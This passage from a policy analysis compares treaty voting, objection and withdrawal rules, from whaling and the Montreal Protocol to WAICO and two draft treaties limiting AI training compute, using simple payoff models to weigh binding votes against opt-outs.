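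Most governments ban or restrict the drugs on the UN lists, but some openly allow recreational use of cannabis. The 1961 convention limits Schedule I drugs, including cannabis, to medical and scientific use, yet Uruguay legalised recreational cannabis in 2013 and Canada did so in 2018. Both countries stayed in the treaty and voted in 2020 to loosen the listing of cannabis.

An opt-out like the one in the 1971 convention would not have helped Canada or Uruguay. Countries can use it only within 180 days after a drug is added, and cannabis had been on the 1961 list for half a century when the two countries legalized it.

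## When outvoted states comply, object or leave

Canada and Uruguay broke a rule of the drug treaty and remained members. A government that loses a vote can also lawfully obey the new rule, object to it if the treaty allows that, or leave. The table compares the cases so far, and its fifth column lists what a state would lose by being outside the treaty.

| Rule | Vote needed | Opt-out | Outvoted state | Cost of staying outside | Result |
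| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whaling ban, 1982 | Three-quarters | Objection, no reasons needed | Norway | Low: coastal hunt, home market | Objected and stayed |
| Whaling ban, 1982 | Three-quarters | Same | Japan | High in the 1980s, low by 2019 | Objected, gave up the objection, left 30 years later |
| Whaling ban, 1982 | Three-quarters | Same, but missed the deadline | Iceland | Low: helped found a rival body | Left, then returned with a reservation |
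| Whaling ban, 1982 | Three-quarters | Same, but did not use it | Brazil | Not tested | Obeyed and stayed |
| Montreal adjustments | Two-thirds, with a majority of both developing and developed countries | None | None so far | High for importers and aid recipients | Consensus every time; nobody left |
| Shipping emissions, 2025 | Two-thirds | Objection, but foreign ports still apply the rule | None: no adoption vote | High: the rule reaches ships abroad | American pressure helped to stop adoption |
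| Aviation standards | Two-thirds of the Council | Notified difference, at any time | Seldom the reason for a difference | High for states whose airlines fly abroad | Nearly all states declined something and stayed |
| Health regulations, 2024 | Members agreed by consensus | Rejection within ten months | None | Low for the United States | United States rejected them, having already given notice to leave |
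| Atlantic halibut quota, 1995 | Vote of the members | Objection, no reasons needed | European Union | Low: high-seas fishery | Objected; Canada seized a ship; the two sides settled |
| South Pacific quotas, 2018 and 2023 | Three-quarters | Objection with grounds, an equivalent measure and a review | Ecuador, Russia | Not tested | Objected, accepted the review and stayed |
| Novichok listing, 2019 | Two-thirds | None | None: consensus | High: suspicion of hiding weapons | Listing binds everyone |
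| Cannabis listing, 2020 | Simple majority of 53 states | None | 25 states, including China and Russia | Not tested | Losers had nothing new to do |

The whaling and fishing rows are the only ones in which a government clearly lost a vote and then faced a costly rule. In the other rows, the members agreed, the rule failed before adoption, or the losing side didn't have to change anything. Most of the evidence these cases offer about real conflict therefore comes from whaling and fishing.

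Japan and Iceland left without an objection in force, but Brazil had none either, and it stayed.

### A small model of the choice

Suppose membership is worth M to an outvoted government, and being outside the treaty is worth O. Obeying the new rule reduces the value of membership by C, while objecting reduces it by S, through foreign pressure and lost reputation. The government gets M − C if it obeys, M − S if it objects and O if it leaves, and it picks the option with the largest value.

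If M is 10, O is 4 and S is 3, in arbitrary units, objecting is worth 7 and leaving is worth 4, however burdensome the rule is.

| Cost of the rule (C) | Value of obeying | Choice with no right to object | Choice with the right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | Obey | Obey |
| 5 | 5 | Obey | Object |
| 8 | 2 | Leave | Object |

The right to object keeps the state with a cost of 8 in the treaty, but it also frees the state with a cost of 5, which would otherwise have obeyed. Without the right, a state obeys if the rule costs it less than M − O, which is 6 here, but with the right that threshold falls to S, which is 3. The treaty therefore keeps the states with costs above 6 as members but loses the compliance of those with costs between 3 and 6.

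Suppose a vote leaves ten states in the minority: two with a cost of 2, four with a cost of 5 and four with a cost of 8. Without the right to object, the six with costs of 2 or 5 obey and the four with a cost of 8 leave. With it, two obey, eight object and nobody leaves. The right therefore keeps four members in the treaty, but four states that would have obeyed the rule now object to it. That is a good trade if the four members that stay would still pay dues, share data and follow the other rules, and a bad one if the new rule is the main reason for having the treaty.

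The trade improves if objecting is harder. Raising S from 3 to 5.5 makes an objection worth 4.5. The state with a cost of 5 now prefers to obey, and the state with a cost of 8 still prefers objecting to leaving. In this example, any S between 5 and 6 gives the best available result, with six states obeying, four objecting and none leaving. If S rises above 6, the right to object is useless, because a state unwilling to obey would rather leave than object.

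This is a reason to like the South Pacific procedure, which makes an objector defend its grounds before a panel. But the target is narrow, and drafters don't know M or O for each government. A government that wants an exemption also has an incentive to exaggerate C. American pressure on Japan in the 1980s also raised S, and it worked partly because Japan's scientific permits kept C low.

Drafters can also penalize states outside the treaty. If they lower O from 4 to 0 this way and remove the right to object, the state with a cost of 8 gets 2 by obeying and nothing by leaving, so it stays and obeys. Penalties on outsiders can therefore keep a state in the treaty, as an objection right does, without giving up compliance. This works only if the penalties replace the right. If a treaty has both, the same state would still object, because objecting is worth 7. The Montreal Protocol fits this pattern,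 since it restricts trade with outsiders and allows no objections to adjustments.

O is hard to lower for a large economy that can make what it needs at home. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty signed by China and the NATO states in which no member can switch off another's AI hardware. Finke expects material penalties to matter little to the great powers in that case. They would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and even that incentive would depend on whether a violator still needed to trade with everyone else.

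### What the model leaves out

The model starts after the vote, but a government that expects a costly rule can campaign against it beforehand. A usable opt-out can make such a campaign less likely. Suppose campaigning costs 2 and defeats the rule half the time. For a state with a cost of 8 and a right to object, campaigning is worth 6.5 on average (half of 10 plus half of 7, minus 2), so it does better to wait and object for 7. Without that right, campaigning is worth 5 on average and waiting is worth only 4, so it campaigns.

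This doesn't work if the opt-out leaves most of the harm in place, as in the shipping dispute. If an objection removes only 2 of the 8 units of harm, it is worth 1, and the state must again choose between fighting and leaving.

The majority can look ahead too, and *Insuring the weak*, by the political scientists Benjamin Daßler, Tim Heinkelmann-Wild and Martijn Huysmans, models this possibility. In the model, a powerful core proposes a policy that benefits itself at the expense of weaker members, who then accept it, veto it if they can, or leave. "Weak" here means likely to be outvoted, so a rich country with unusual preferences can count as weak.

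Suppose joining gives a weak state 6 units more than staying out. If it can leave freely, the core can take up to 6 from it before it leaves, which would make it no better off than an outsider. If leaving would lose it another 3 units, the core can take up to 9, which would make it 3 worse off than if it had never joined. A veto would let it keep all 6. A government that foresees this won't join without either a veto or a right to leave. The exception is a treaty whose other members would stay bound after the state left, so it could benefit from their restraint.

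A penalty that makes a state obey also encourages the majority to ask more of it, which complicates the case for penalties. With O at 4, a majority that wants to keep the state can't impose a rule whose burden on it exceeds 6. With O at 0, the limit rises to 10. A government may anticipate this when it decides whether to join. A ban on trade with all outsiders pushes governments to join, because it hurts states that never joined as well as those that left. A fee or long delay for leaving hurts only members, so it gives a wary government a reason to stay out.

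Domestic politics can change these payoffs or add new ones. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) note that a promise to leave can appeal to certain groups of voters. If a leader gains 4 units of support at home by leaving, exit is worth 8 and an objection only 7, so an opt-out from a single rule would not stop that government from leaving. Elections also change who weighs the payoffs, which is how the United States came to reject health amendments that its own diplomats had supported.

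One state's objection can lead others to object. For example, a quota might reduce a state's payoff by 2 while its main competitor obeys, and by 4 once the competitor is free to undercut it. At first the state obeys, for a payoff of 8. After the competitor objects, obeying would give the state 6 and objecting would give it 7, so it objects too. In the whaling case, the chain of objections stopped early, probably because few countries still wanted to hunt whales.

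The model also omits cheating. A government that expects to escape detection can keep M, avoid most of C and never incur S, which may be its best option. The model suits rules that others can check, such as the size of a declared catch, much better than rules about secret laboratories.

### How often states leave, and which ones

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas have compiled the broadest count of withdrawals from international organisations. Their data cover 198 countries and 534 organisations and come from news archives, the organisations' records and other sources. They found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, an average of three to four a year. The rate has not risen recently, although the number of organisations has grown.

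Two of their findings fit the model. States are more likely to withdraw when their preferences are far from those of the other members, and such states would presumably lose more votes and find the resulting rules more burdensome. Withdrawal also damages a state's reputation as a reliable partner, which lowers O. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) explain that joining an organisation constrains a government, so markets and other governments may trust it less once it leaves.

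Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that declining powers leave more often than rising ones, which fits the model less neatly. They argue that a declining state has its best bargaining position now, so it threatens to leave while the threat still counts. In the model, leaving is final, whereas they see it mostly as a late move in a negotiation.

Much of the record supports them. They say that, by some calculations, governments don't carry out about 90 percent of their threats to withdraw. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for itself and cancelled its departure before the waiting period ended. About half of the states that leave come back. The Netherlands left the whaling commission in 1959, returned in 1962, left again in 1970 and returned in 1977. The United States has left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, twice,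 and its third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026.

A separate count suggests that states carry out threats to leave more often than that. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) looked only at organisations with regional membership and found more than 120 threats and over 50 actual exits since 1945. Some of those states may have left without threatening first, so the two numbers don't give a rate. Still, they are hard to reconcile with nine threats in ten being empty, unless regional organisations are unusual or the two teams define a threat differently.

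One state's departure doesn't usually lead others to leave, but a powerful state's departure makes others more likely. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries had left by 2017, including France, Belgium and New Zealand. They may have been following Britain or just shared its complaints.

Organisations usually survive when member states leave. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that withdrawals are generally linked to an organisation's collapse. In later work, they add that the risk rises when a founding member leaves. But an organisation can survive without remaining useful. If the United States left an agency that limited dangerous AI training, the agency could keep its staff and meetings but have very little to regulate.

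The same researchers find no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals from it, and states are no more likely to leave bodies with tough enforcement. These findings offer some support for binding votes, but an organisation's overall authority is a crude proxy for what happens after a government loses a particular vote, and a count of exits can't show how many outvoted governments stayed and obeyed.

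### Exit clauses as insurance

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examines the texts of a random sample of 142 treaties registered with the United Nations. Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that 60 percent of them had a clause allowing exit, including nearly all the human rights treaties but fewer than half of the security treaties. Most of the sampled treaties are between two states, and Helfer suspects that exit clauses are more common in treaties with more parties.

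Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. A government that can leave if things go badly is more willing to join and to accept demanding obligations. But members may use the clause whenever a rule becomes inconvenient, and others who expect this may invest less in complying. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) supports this concern with a formal model of governments unsure about their own future policies. In the model, the possibility of exit reduces how much cooperation it makes sense to agree on at the start. Yet the best agreement still carries some chance that a member will leave, because ruling out exit completely would mean agreeing to too little cooperation.

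Daßler and his co-authors used data on 264 organisations founded between 1944 and 2014 to test the idea that exit clauses serve as insurance for states that expect to be outvoted. If they do, the clauses should be rarer in organisations where each member has a veto.

| Voting rule | Organisations | With an exit clause | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41% |
| Majority, one vote per state | 122 | 70 | 57% |
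| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 | 77% |

The pattern holds when Daßler and colleagues control for the subject of the treaty, the number of members and differences in their power. The estimated chance of an exit clause is then about 40 percent under unanimity and almost 70 percent under the other voting rules. There are many exceptions. Fifty-two majority-vote bodies, including the World Health Organization, have no exit clause. The study's categories also combine simple majorities with three-quarters majorities, and binding decisions with recommendations.

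Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans quote an adviser to the American State Department on the founding of the International Monetary Fund in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*. The adviser thought that small countries' freedom to withdraw "acts as a brake" on the states with the most votes.

*Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) cites Barbara Koremenos's finding that notice periods tend to be longer in treaties with an enforcement problem, where each member is tempted to break the rules while the others keep them. A treaty limiting AI training would have this problem. Finke nevertheless recommends only four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, because an outsider might start building one while members were still waiting to be released. About seven in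 ten of the 86 agreements that Finke uses for comparison, taken from Koremenos and Nau, have longer notice periods. A short period protects members against outsiders, but it also gives the remaining members less time to persuade a departing member to stay.

### States choose where to accept binding votes

All of this evidence has the same weakness, because governments choose which decisions to put to a binding vote and tend to pick those where they expect to lose little.

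Suppose a group of states writes two treaties, with M at 10 and O at 4 in both. The first covers technical standards that never cost any state more than 4, and its votes bind every member. The second covers an industry where some rules cost 8, and it allows objections. No state leaves the first treaty. Under the second, many states object, and a state that misses the deadline for objecting leaves. If the second treaty adopted binding votes, every state facing a cost above 6 would leave. A researcher who compared only the two treaties' records might miss this and conclude that binding votes produce loyal members.

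Drafters have sorted decisions this way within a single treaty. The Montreal Protocol excludes new chemicals from binding votes, and the chemical weapons treaty excludes challenge inspections.

Counts of withdrawals also leave out any government that never signed because it expected the treaty to go badly for it. Other governments join only on special terms. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that a state expecting to grow more powerful gives up some of its future ability to renegotiate when it accepts barriers to leaving. Before joining, it will therefore often want either easier exit or a larger share of the benefits. Countries that expect to become stronger in AI might bargain in the same way.

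Statistical controls can't fully solve this. Daßler and colleagues say they don't claim that majority voting causes exit clauses, because founders settle both at the same time and for reasons that are hard to measure, such as how much each state expects to gain. The finding that authority doesn't drive states away has the same problem, because governments may give authority mainly to bodies whose members already agree.

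Comparing states under the same rule avoids part of this problem. The contrast between Norway and Iceland is closer to an experiment than anything in the large datasets, but it is only one pair of countries, and Iceland's failure to object may reflect another difference between them. Members of the north-west Atlantic fisheries body replaced an unconditional right to object with a conditional one, so researchers could also compare objections before and after that change, with roughly the same members and fish.

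Binding votes have caused little conflict, but until someone has better evidence, that record is a poor guide to what would happen if a treaty used them for decisions that governments have so far not put to a binding vote. A compute threshold that stopped the leading American or Chinese companies from training their next model would be such a decision.

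## Decision rules in AI organisations and draft AI treaties

No international body can yet limit the training of AI models. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 governments agreed to create in Shanghai in July 2026, will take votes, but its members don't appear to have promised to obey the results. Two unofficial draft treaties would limit training. Under one, the United States and China could each veto a new compute threshold, while under the other, a council of 15 states could impose one on both countries.

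### How the Shanghai organisation will vote

China proposed WAICO and will host it. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the first signatories. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of July. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that WAICO had 38 founding members by November and that China had become the first to ratify. The United States is not a member.

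According to a commentary by the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras, article 7 of the founding agreement has members take decisions at plenary sessions of a Council, with two-thirds of them present. They first try for consensus. If "every effort" to reach it fails, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. The table applies these rules to different membership sizes, assuming nobody abstains.

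| Members | Needed for a quorum | Fewest yes votes that can pass a decision | No votes that block it if every member votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 13 |

Magliveras puts the smallest winning vote among 29 members at 13, but it should be 14, because 13 out of 20 is 65 percent, just short of two-thirds. Fewer than half the members could still take a decision for all of them, with 14 votes out of 29 members or 18 out of 38.

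Abstentions could lower these numbers further. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Global Green Growth Institute* defines members "present and voting" as those that cast a yes or no vote. If WAICO counts votes the same way and five of the 20 states at a meeting abstain, ten yes votes are enough.

The three-member case matters because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that one vote could then carry a decision, though this could happen only if the other state at the meeting abstains. The more practical concern is that the Council still has to adopt its financial regulations and probably its rules of procedure, and the first few states to ratify could settle these before most of the founders have a vote.

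A low threshold for starting avoids the delays that ratification causes elsewhere. The Council of Europe concluded a convention on AI and human rights in September 2024, but according to Magliveras, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it by mid-2026 and none had ratified it.

### Would a Council decision bind its members?

The Council's decisions probably would not be binding, at least on technical standards. Magliveras describes no clause that makes them binding and no procedure for opting out of them. An international organisation normally has only the powers that its members have given it, so without such a clause a vote on testing methods would be a recommendation.

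WAICO's functions under Article 3 include coordinating technical standards, sharing good practice and matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it. The article also limits WAICO to civilian AI.

Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO could issue legally binding principles or guidelines without negotiating another treaty. If the Council tried this, an outvoted member could argue that the Council had no such power. But if the member lost that argument, it apparently could not decline the rule without leaving the organisation.

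Members have a clearer duty to pay. The Council sets their annual contributions using the Universal Postal Union's classes for its own members, and may also consider each country's wealth. A state can leave with at least a year's written notice, but it still owes any unpaid contributions. For now, an outvoted member is therefore more likely to have to pay a contribution it disagrees with than to follow a rule it can't accept.

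China has no veto in WAICO. If all 38 founders joined and voted, China would need 12 allies to block a decision. It expects the organisation to concentrate on practical cooperation and on building AI skills in developing countries. Votes on matters such as training courses are unlikely to hurt Chinese AI companies, so China may have accepted the lack of a veto easily.

### A council of the United States and China

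The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, argues that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers, aims to prevent this. Its main limit is a ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and get approval for them.

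These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the treaty would allow.

Article III creates an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the council "initially and perhaps ultimately" a body of two. It can act only when both members agree. A separate technical body, run by a Director-General, updates the thresholds and definitions, and either council member can veto its decisions.

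The other parties have no vote on a threshold and no right to object. The council may invite some of them to join its discussions. Under article XIV they may also recommend amendments, but the council doesn't have to adopt them. If the United States and China agree on an amendment to the treaty's main text, it binds every party without ratification. This goes further than the Montreal Protocol, whose amendments need ratification.

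The two leading states would also control individual training runs in other countries. Every run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse it. A Brazilian university, for example, would need permission from both governments to train a medium-sized model, unless the technical body had exempted that type of work. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments.

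### An emergency cut, day by day

The Director-General can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, for example if researchers discovered a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the usual computation.

1. On day 0 the Director-General lowers the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. The new limit binds every party immediately.
2. A French company has approval for a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP and now has to stop. The French government can complain, but it can't vote against the change or object to it.
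3. The United States and China have until day 30 to approve the lower limit. Either could apparently end it sooner, because each has a veto over the technical body's decisions.
4. China approves and the United States doesn't. After day 30 the limit returns to 10²⁴ FLOP, and the French company can ask to resume.

This is much faster than a Montreal adjustment, which takes more than a year. But it stays fast only as long as both leading states tolerate the change.

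If they disagree, the existing threshold stays in place and becomes less strict as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after three years what once took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A government that vetoed every cut to the threshold would therefore get a weaker rule each year without having to win a vote. The draft restricts research into more efficient training partly to prevent this, but Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue anyway.

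The vetoes also make it hard to lift the limits. If alignment researchers found a reliable way to make superintelligent AI safe, either council member could still veto lifting the ban, much as a minority of whaling commission members can preserve the moratorium. Scher and colleagues regard this as a strength because it protects the treaty from short-term pressure to weaken it.

Finke suggests limiting AI development for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safely resuming it. Finke recognises that governments might resist handing this judgement to experts. They could, for example, weigh mass unemployment against human extinction differently from the experts, or be willing to take more risk. Governments are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little control over such choices.

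### Why the authors want so few votes

Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for the small council. The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement can work unless both take part. And the fewer states that have to agree to a change, the faster they can adapt the treaty to new technology. Scher and colleagues leave open whether other powerful states should have seats, and expect governments to settle this in negotiations.

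They also consider an opt-out dangerous. In their view, one superintelligent system built anywhere could kill everyone, so a threshold that exempts even one state might protect nobody. Readers who think the risk is smaller, or that it comes mainly from misuse by criminals, could reasonably be more willing to let a state object.

Other governments would probably complain that under the treaty they would have to obey rules made by two rivals. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, told the Shanghai meeting that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as Xinhua reports. He was welcoming WAICO, but his words apply even more strongly to a council of two. Even in the UN Security Council, which smaller states often criticise as undemocratic, the five permanent members can't impose a decision alone, because the council needs nine votes out of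 15 to act.

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join anyway. They think governments will come to understand the danger, and that the United States and China could offer protection and access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, threaten sanctions. This is plausible for small countries that import all their chips. It is less clear for Britain, France or India, which have more to lose by giving up control and could bargain together for seats.

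### Leaving means giving up the chips

Under article XV, a party may leave if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends. During that year it has to remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory, or disable them permanently.

"Large" means anything more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university laboratory might own that many. A state that left would therefore lose far more than its biggest companies' data centres.

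After a country left the treaty, others could still act against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligent AI. Article XII allows sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions for leaving go beyond anything they could readily find in earlier treaties. They justify these conditions by the danger that one country's departure would start a race. They also point out that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

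These terms would make exit almost worthless for most states. Countries that never joined would also be denied the chips, which gives governments a reason to join. But a wary government might demand a seat or a veto before signing, since it would have little protection afterwards against heavy demands from the two council members.

The terms would be much harder to enforce against the United States or China. A departing state can hand over its chips only to an authority that the Executive Council approves, and the draft doesn't suspend a council member's vote during its year of notice. If the United States were leaving, it could therefore refuse to approve any arrangement for its own chips. It would still be required to disable them, but if it didn't, China's remaining options would be sanctions or an attack on a nuclear-armed country.

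The authors mention stronger methods, which they left out of the draft to keep its deterrents to a minimum. Each side could install switches that let it permanently shut down the other's chips, or governments could keep important data centres in third countries that could seize them.

### The same limits with a majority vote

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book about the same danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has much of the same text. It sets the same training limits and also lets the head of the technical staff change them for 30 days. But a council of 15 states decides what happens next. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the remaining parties elect the other ten for two-year terms.

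The council first seeks consensus on a new threshold. If it has not reached consensus after 24 hours, a simple majority of those voting decides. The quorum is ten members, so six votes can be enough. If all 15 members vote, eight can lower the limit even if the United States and China both oppose it, because their permanent seats carry no veto.

The main text is much harder to change. Under Article XIV of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, an amendment needs every party's acceptance. If the council recommends an amendment, silence for 90 days counts as acceptance, but a single rejection blocks it. The procedure resembles Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, except that an objection there sends the proposal to a vote.

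| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who confirms a lower training limit | The United States and China | A council of 15 states |
| Votes needed | Both | A majority of those voting |
| Result if only the United States votes no | The old limit returns | The lower limit binds everyone |
| Brazil's role | None, unless the council adds it | A vote while it holds an elected seat |
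| Who can block a change to the main text | The United States or China | Any party |

The majority rule gives other countries a real say, but it seems to offer the leading AI states too little protection. The power to block changes to the treaty's wording is a poor safeguard if a government cannot also block changes to its most important number. Under this draft, eight governments could vote for a lower limit that forbids the largest US companies to train new models, even if most of the eight have no large AI companies of their own.

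Council members might also vote under pressure. More than 100 governments could vote on the shipping framework, and the United States threatened some of them when it came up for adoption. On the council, it would need to sway only a few members. Elected members with two-year terms might be especially easy to pressure, since many would depend on trade with the United States or China.

### Proposals modelled on aviation and satellites

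Earlier plans for an AI agency relied more on trade. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization for civilian AI, modelled partly on the aviation and shipping agencies. It would certify countries instead of companies, and members could ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries. A state could still reject the organisation's standards, but its companies might lose foreign customers.

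Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* suggests that governments build artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Countries that provided more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board, and their votes would depend on their ownership share.

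Votes weighted by investment protect the country that pays most, which would probably be the United States. Forethought thinks that such a project would be more feasible than one led by the UN and would require fewer concessions to authoritarian governments. But it would be less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or even a conflict. Losing either leading state would severely weaken a body meant to restrain both.

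### The United Nations, Washington and Beijing

The UN's work on AI has so far been limited to advice and discussion. The General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras notes that these initiatives can't produce binding law and that governments aren't discussing a UN treaty to regulate AI.

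The United States nevertheless voted against the scientific panel in February 2026 and lost. The panel can only advise, so losing the vote left the United States with no new rule to obey or opt out of. Its vote suggests that it objects to the UN having any role in AI. A UN committee was also divided in a vote on AI on 25 November 2026.

The American position is consistent with the country's conduct elsewhere. The United States wanted explicit acceptance for the shipping framework and rejected the new health rules. An AI agency that bound the United States to its thresholds without the country's express agreement would conflict with both positions.

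China is more willing than the United States to create international AI institutions, and one of WAICO's functions is to support the UN's work on AI. But neither government has agreed to let other states limit what its companies may train. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt, so their plan starts with joint declarations and secure communication between officials, then moves to advance notice of large training runs. The two countries would accept binding limits only after testing verification methods.

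China's acceptance of a two-thirds vote in Shanghai is weak evidence that it would accept one on compute thresholds, where losing a vote could harm it far more.

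## Matching the procedure to the kind of AI rule

Losing a vote on compute thresholds could badly hurt the United States or China, but an AI agency would also vote on matters that neither would leave the agency over, such as the form a developer fills in before a training run. A single procedure for all of these rules would be too weak for some and too harsh for others. The rules differ most in how much one state's opt-out would harm the other members.

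### What one opt-out does to everyone else

If Japan reports training runs in its own format, the agency's staff have to convert the figures, but little else changes. Governments already cope with thousands of small departures from aviation standards. Easy opt-outs also make it easier to revise formats, which an AI agency would have to do often. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the AI research group Epoch AI, shows that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. An agency that counted only computing power would have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

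However, some measurements determine whether a limit has been broken, and a state could escape the limit by opting out of the rule for one of those measurements. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts a training run's operations either as the chips performed them or converted to a 16-bit standard, whichever gives the higher figure. Suppose a company performs 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations in an 8-bit format. The draft counts all of them, so the run breaks the limit of 10²⁴. A state that opted out of this definition and counted each 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one would get 7.5 × 10²³ and call the run legal. Such counting rules should follow the same procedure as the limit. UNEP's *Article 2* shows that the Montreal Protocol uses one procedure for both its cuts and the figures that compare the harm different chemicals do.

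An opt-out from a testing method harms other states more, but they can often protect themselves. If South Korea objects to the agency's test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, other governments can run that test before they admit a Korean model. This doesn't work if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then copy the model.

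An opt-out from a reporting threshold deprives the other members of information, which may lead them to misjudge how far a rival has progressed. An opt-out from a training limit can do much more damage, because each leading state's reason to comply depends on whether the others comply.

Suppose two leading states each value mutual restraint at 10 and a race at 5. If only one state trains, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If each believes that the other will obey with probability p, obeying is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) and training is worth 8p + 5(1 − p). Obeying is better only if p is above 0.6.

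Inspections might raise p to 0.9, which makes obeying worth 9.2 and training 7.7. If one state then opts out of inspections and its rival's estimate of p drops to 0.5, obeying is worth 6 and training 6.5. The rival starts training, although nobody has broken the limit or objected to it. Opting out of the limit brings p down to zero, but opting out of an inspection duty can be almost as harmful.

These numbers are favourable to the treaty because both states prefer mutual restraint to training alone. If training alone were worth 12, each state would train regardless of what it expected the other to do, and the treaty would need penalties as well as inspections.

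A state that obeys a rule that does not bind its rival can also lose its lead quickly. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States stopped at a training limit that China had rejected, China might catch up in about that time.

The effect of opting out of a ban depends on what is banned. If a state opts out of a ban on selling a product, such as software that imitates a person's voice, other states can still keep the product out of their own markets. Opting out of a ban on developing a dangerous kind of system is more like opting out of a training limit.

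The effect of an objection also depends on which country makes it. A small country with no large AI companies could object to a training limit without immediate harm to anyone. But if it had cheap electricity, foreign companies might build data centres there to escape the limit, much as shipowners register their ships in Panama. Members could prevent this by applying the limit to their own companies wherever those companies train their models.

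### Lowering a reporting threshold by 24 votes to 6

Suppose an agency has 30 member states, five of them leading AI states. Developers must report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP before it begins, and the members vote 24 to 6 to lower that threshold to 10²⁵. Companies in each leading state carry out 20 runs a year between the two thresholds, and companies elsewhere carry out none. If everyone complied, the agency would learn of 100 more runs a year.

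The table shows the result if one leading state and five others vote no, and if three leading states and three others do. In both cases, we assume that outvoted leading states use any opt-out they have and that the other opponents don't. We count time from the vote and assume the agency notifies members the same day.

| Procedure | One leading state against | Three leading states against |
| --- | --- | --- |
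| Whaling | Binds 29 states after 180 days; 80 more runs reported | Binds 27 states after 180 days; 40 more runs |
| Montreal, with the leading states as one of the two groups | Binds all 30 after six months; 100 more runs | Fails; no more runs |
| Shipping | Binds 29 after 16 months; 80 more runs | Binds 27 after 16 months; 40 more runs |
| South Pacific | Binds 29 after 90 days; the objector goes to a review panel | Binds 27 after 90 days; the objectors go to a review panel |
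| Chemical weapons | Binds all 30 after 180 days; 100 more runs | Binds all 30 after 180 days; 100 more runs |

Under the whaling procedure, the pause after the first objection gives the other leading states time to reconsider. If three leading states opposed the lower threshold, the two that voted for it would have to report their runs and their rivals would not. If those two also objected, the threshold would bind only the 25 states that had nothing to report.

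The Montreal procedure needs a majority in each group, so at least three of the five leading states must vote yes. If one of them votes no, the rule can still pass and bind all five, but if three vote no, it fails and binds none. The procedure therefore protects the leading states as a group but not individually. If only the United States and China voted no, the other three could still form the group's majority and bind them both. If the group consisted of just those two countries, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto.

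Members would therefore dispute who belongs in the leading group. If two more states qualified and supported the change, the group would vote 4 to 3 in favour, and the three opponents could no longer block it. A treaty could tie membership to a measurable fact, such as hosting a company that has trained a model above a stated size in the past two years.

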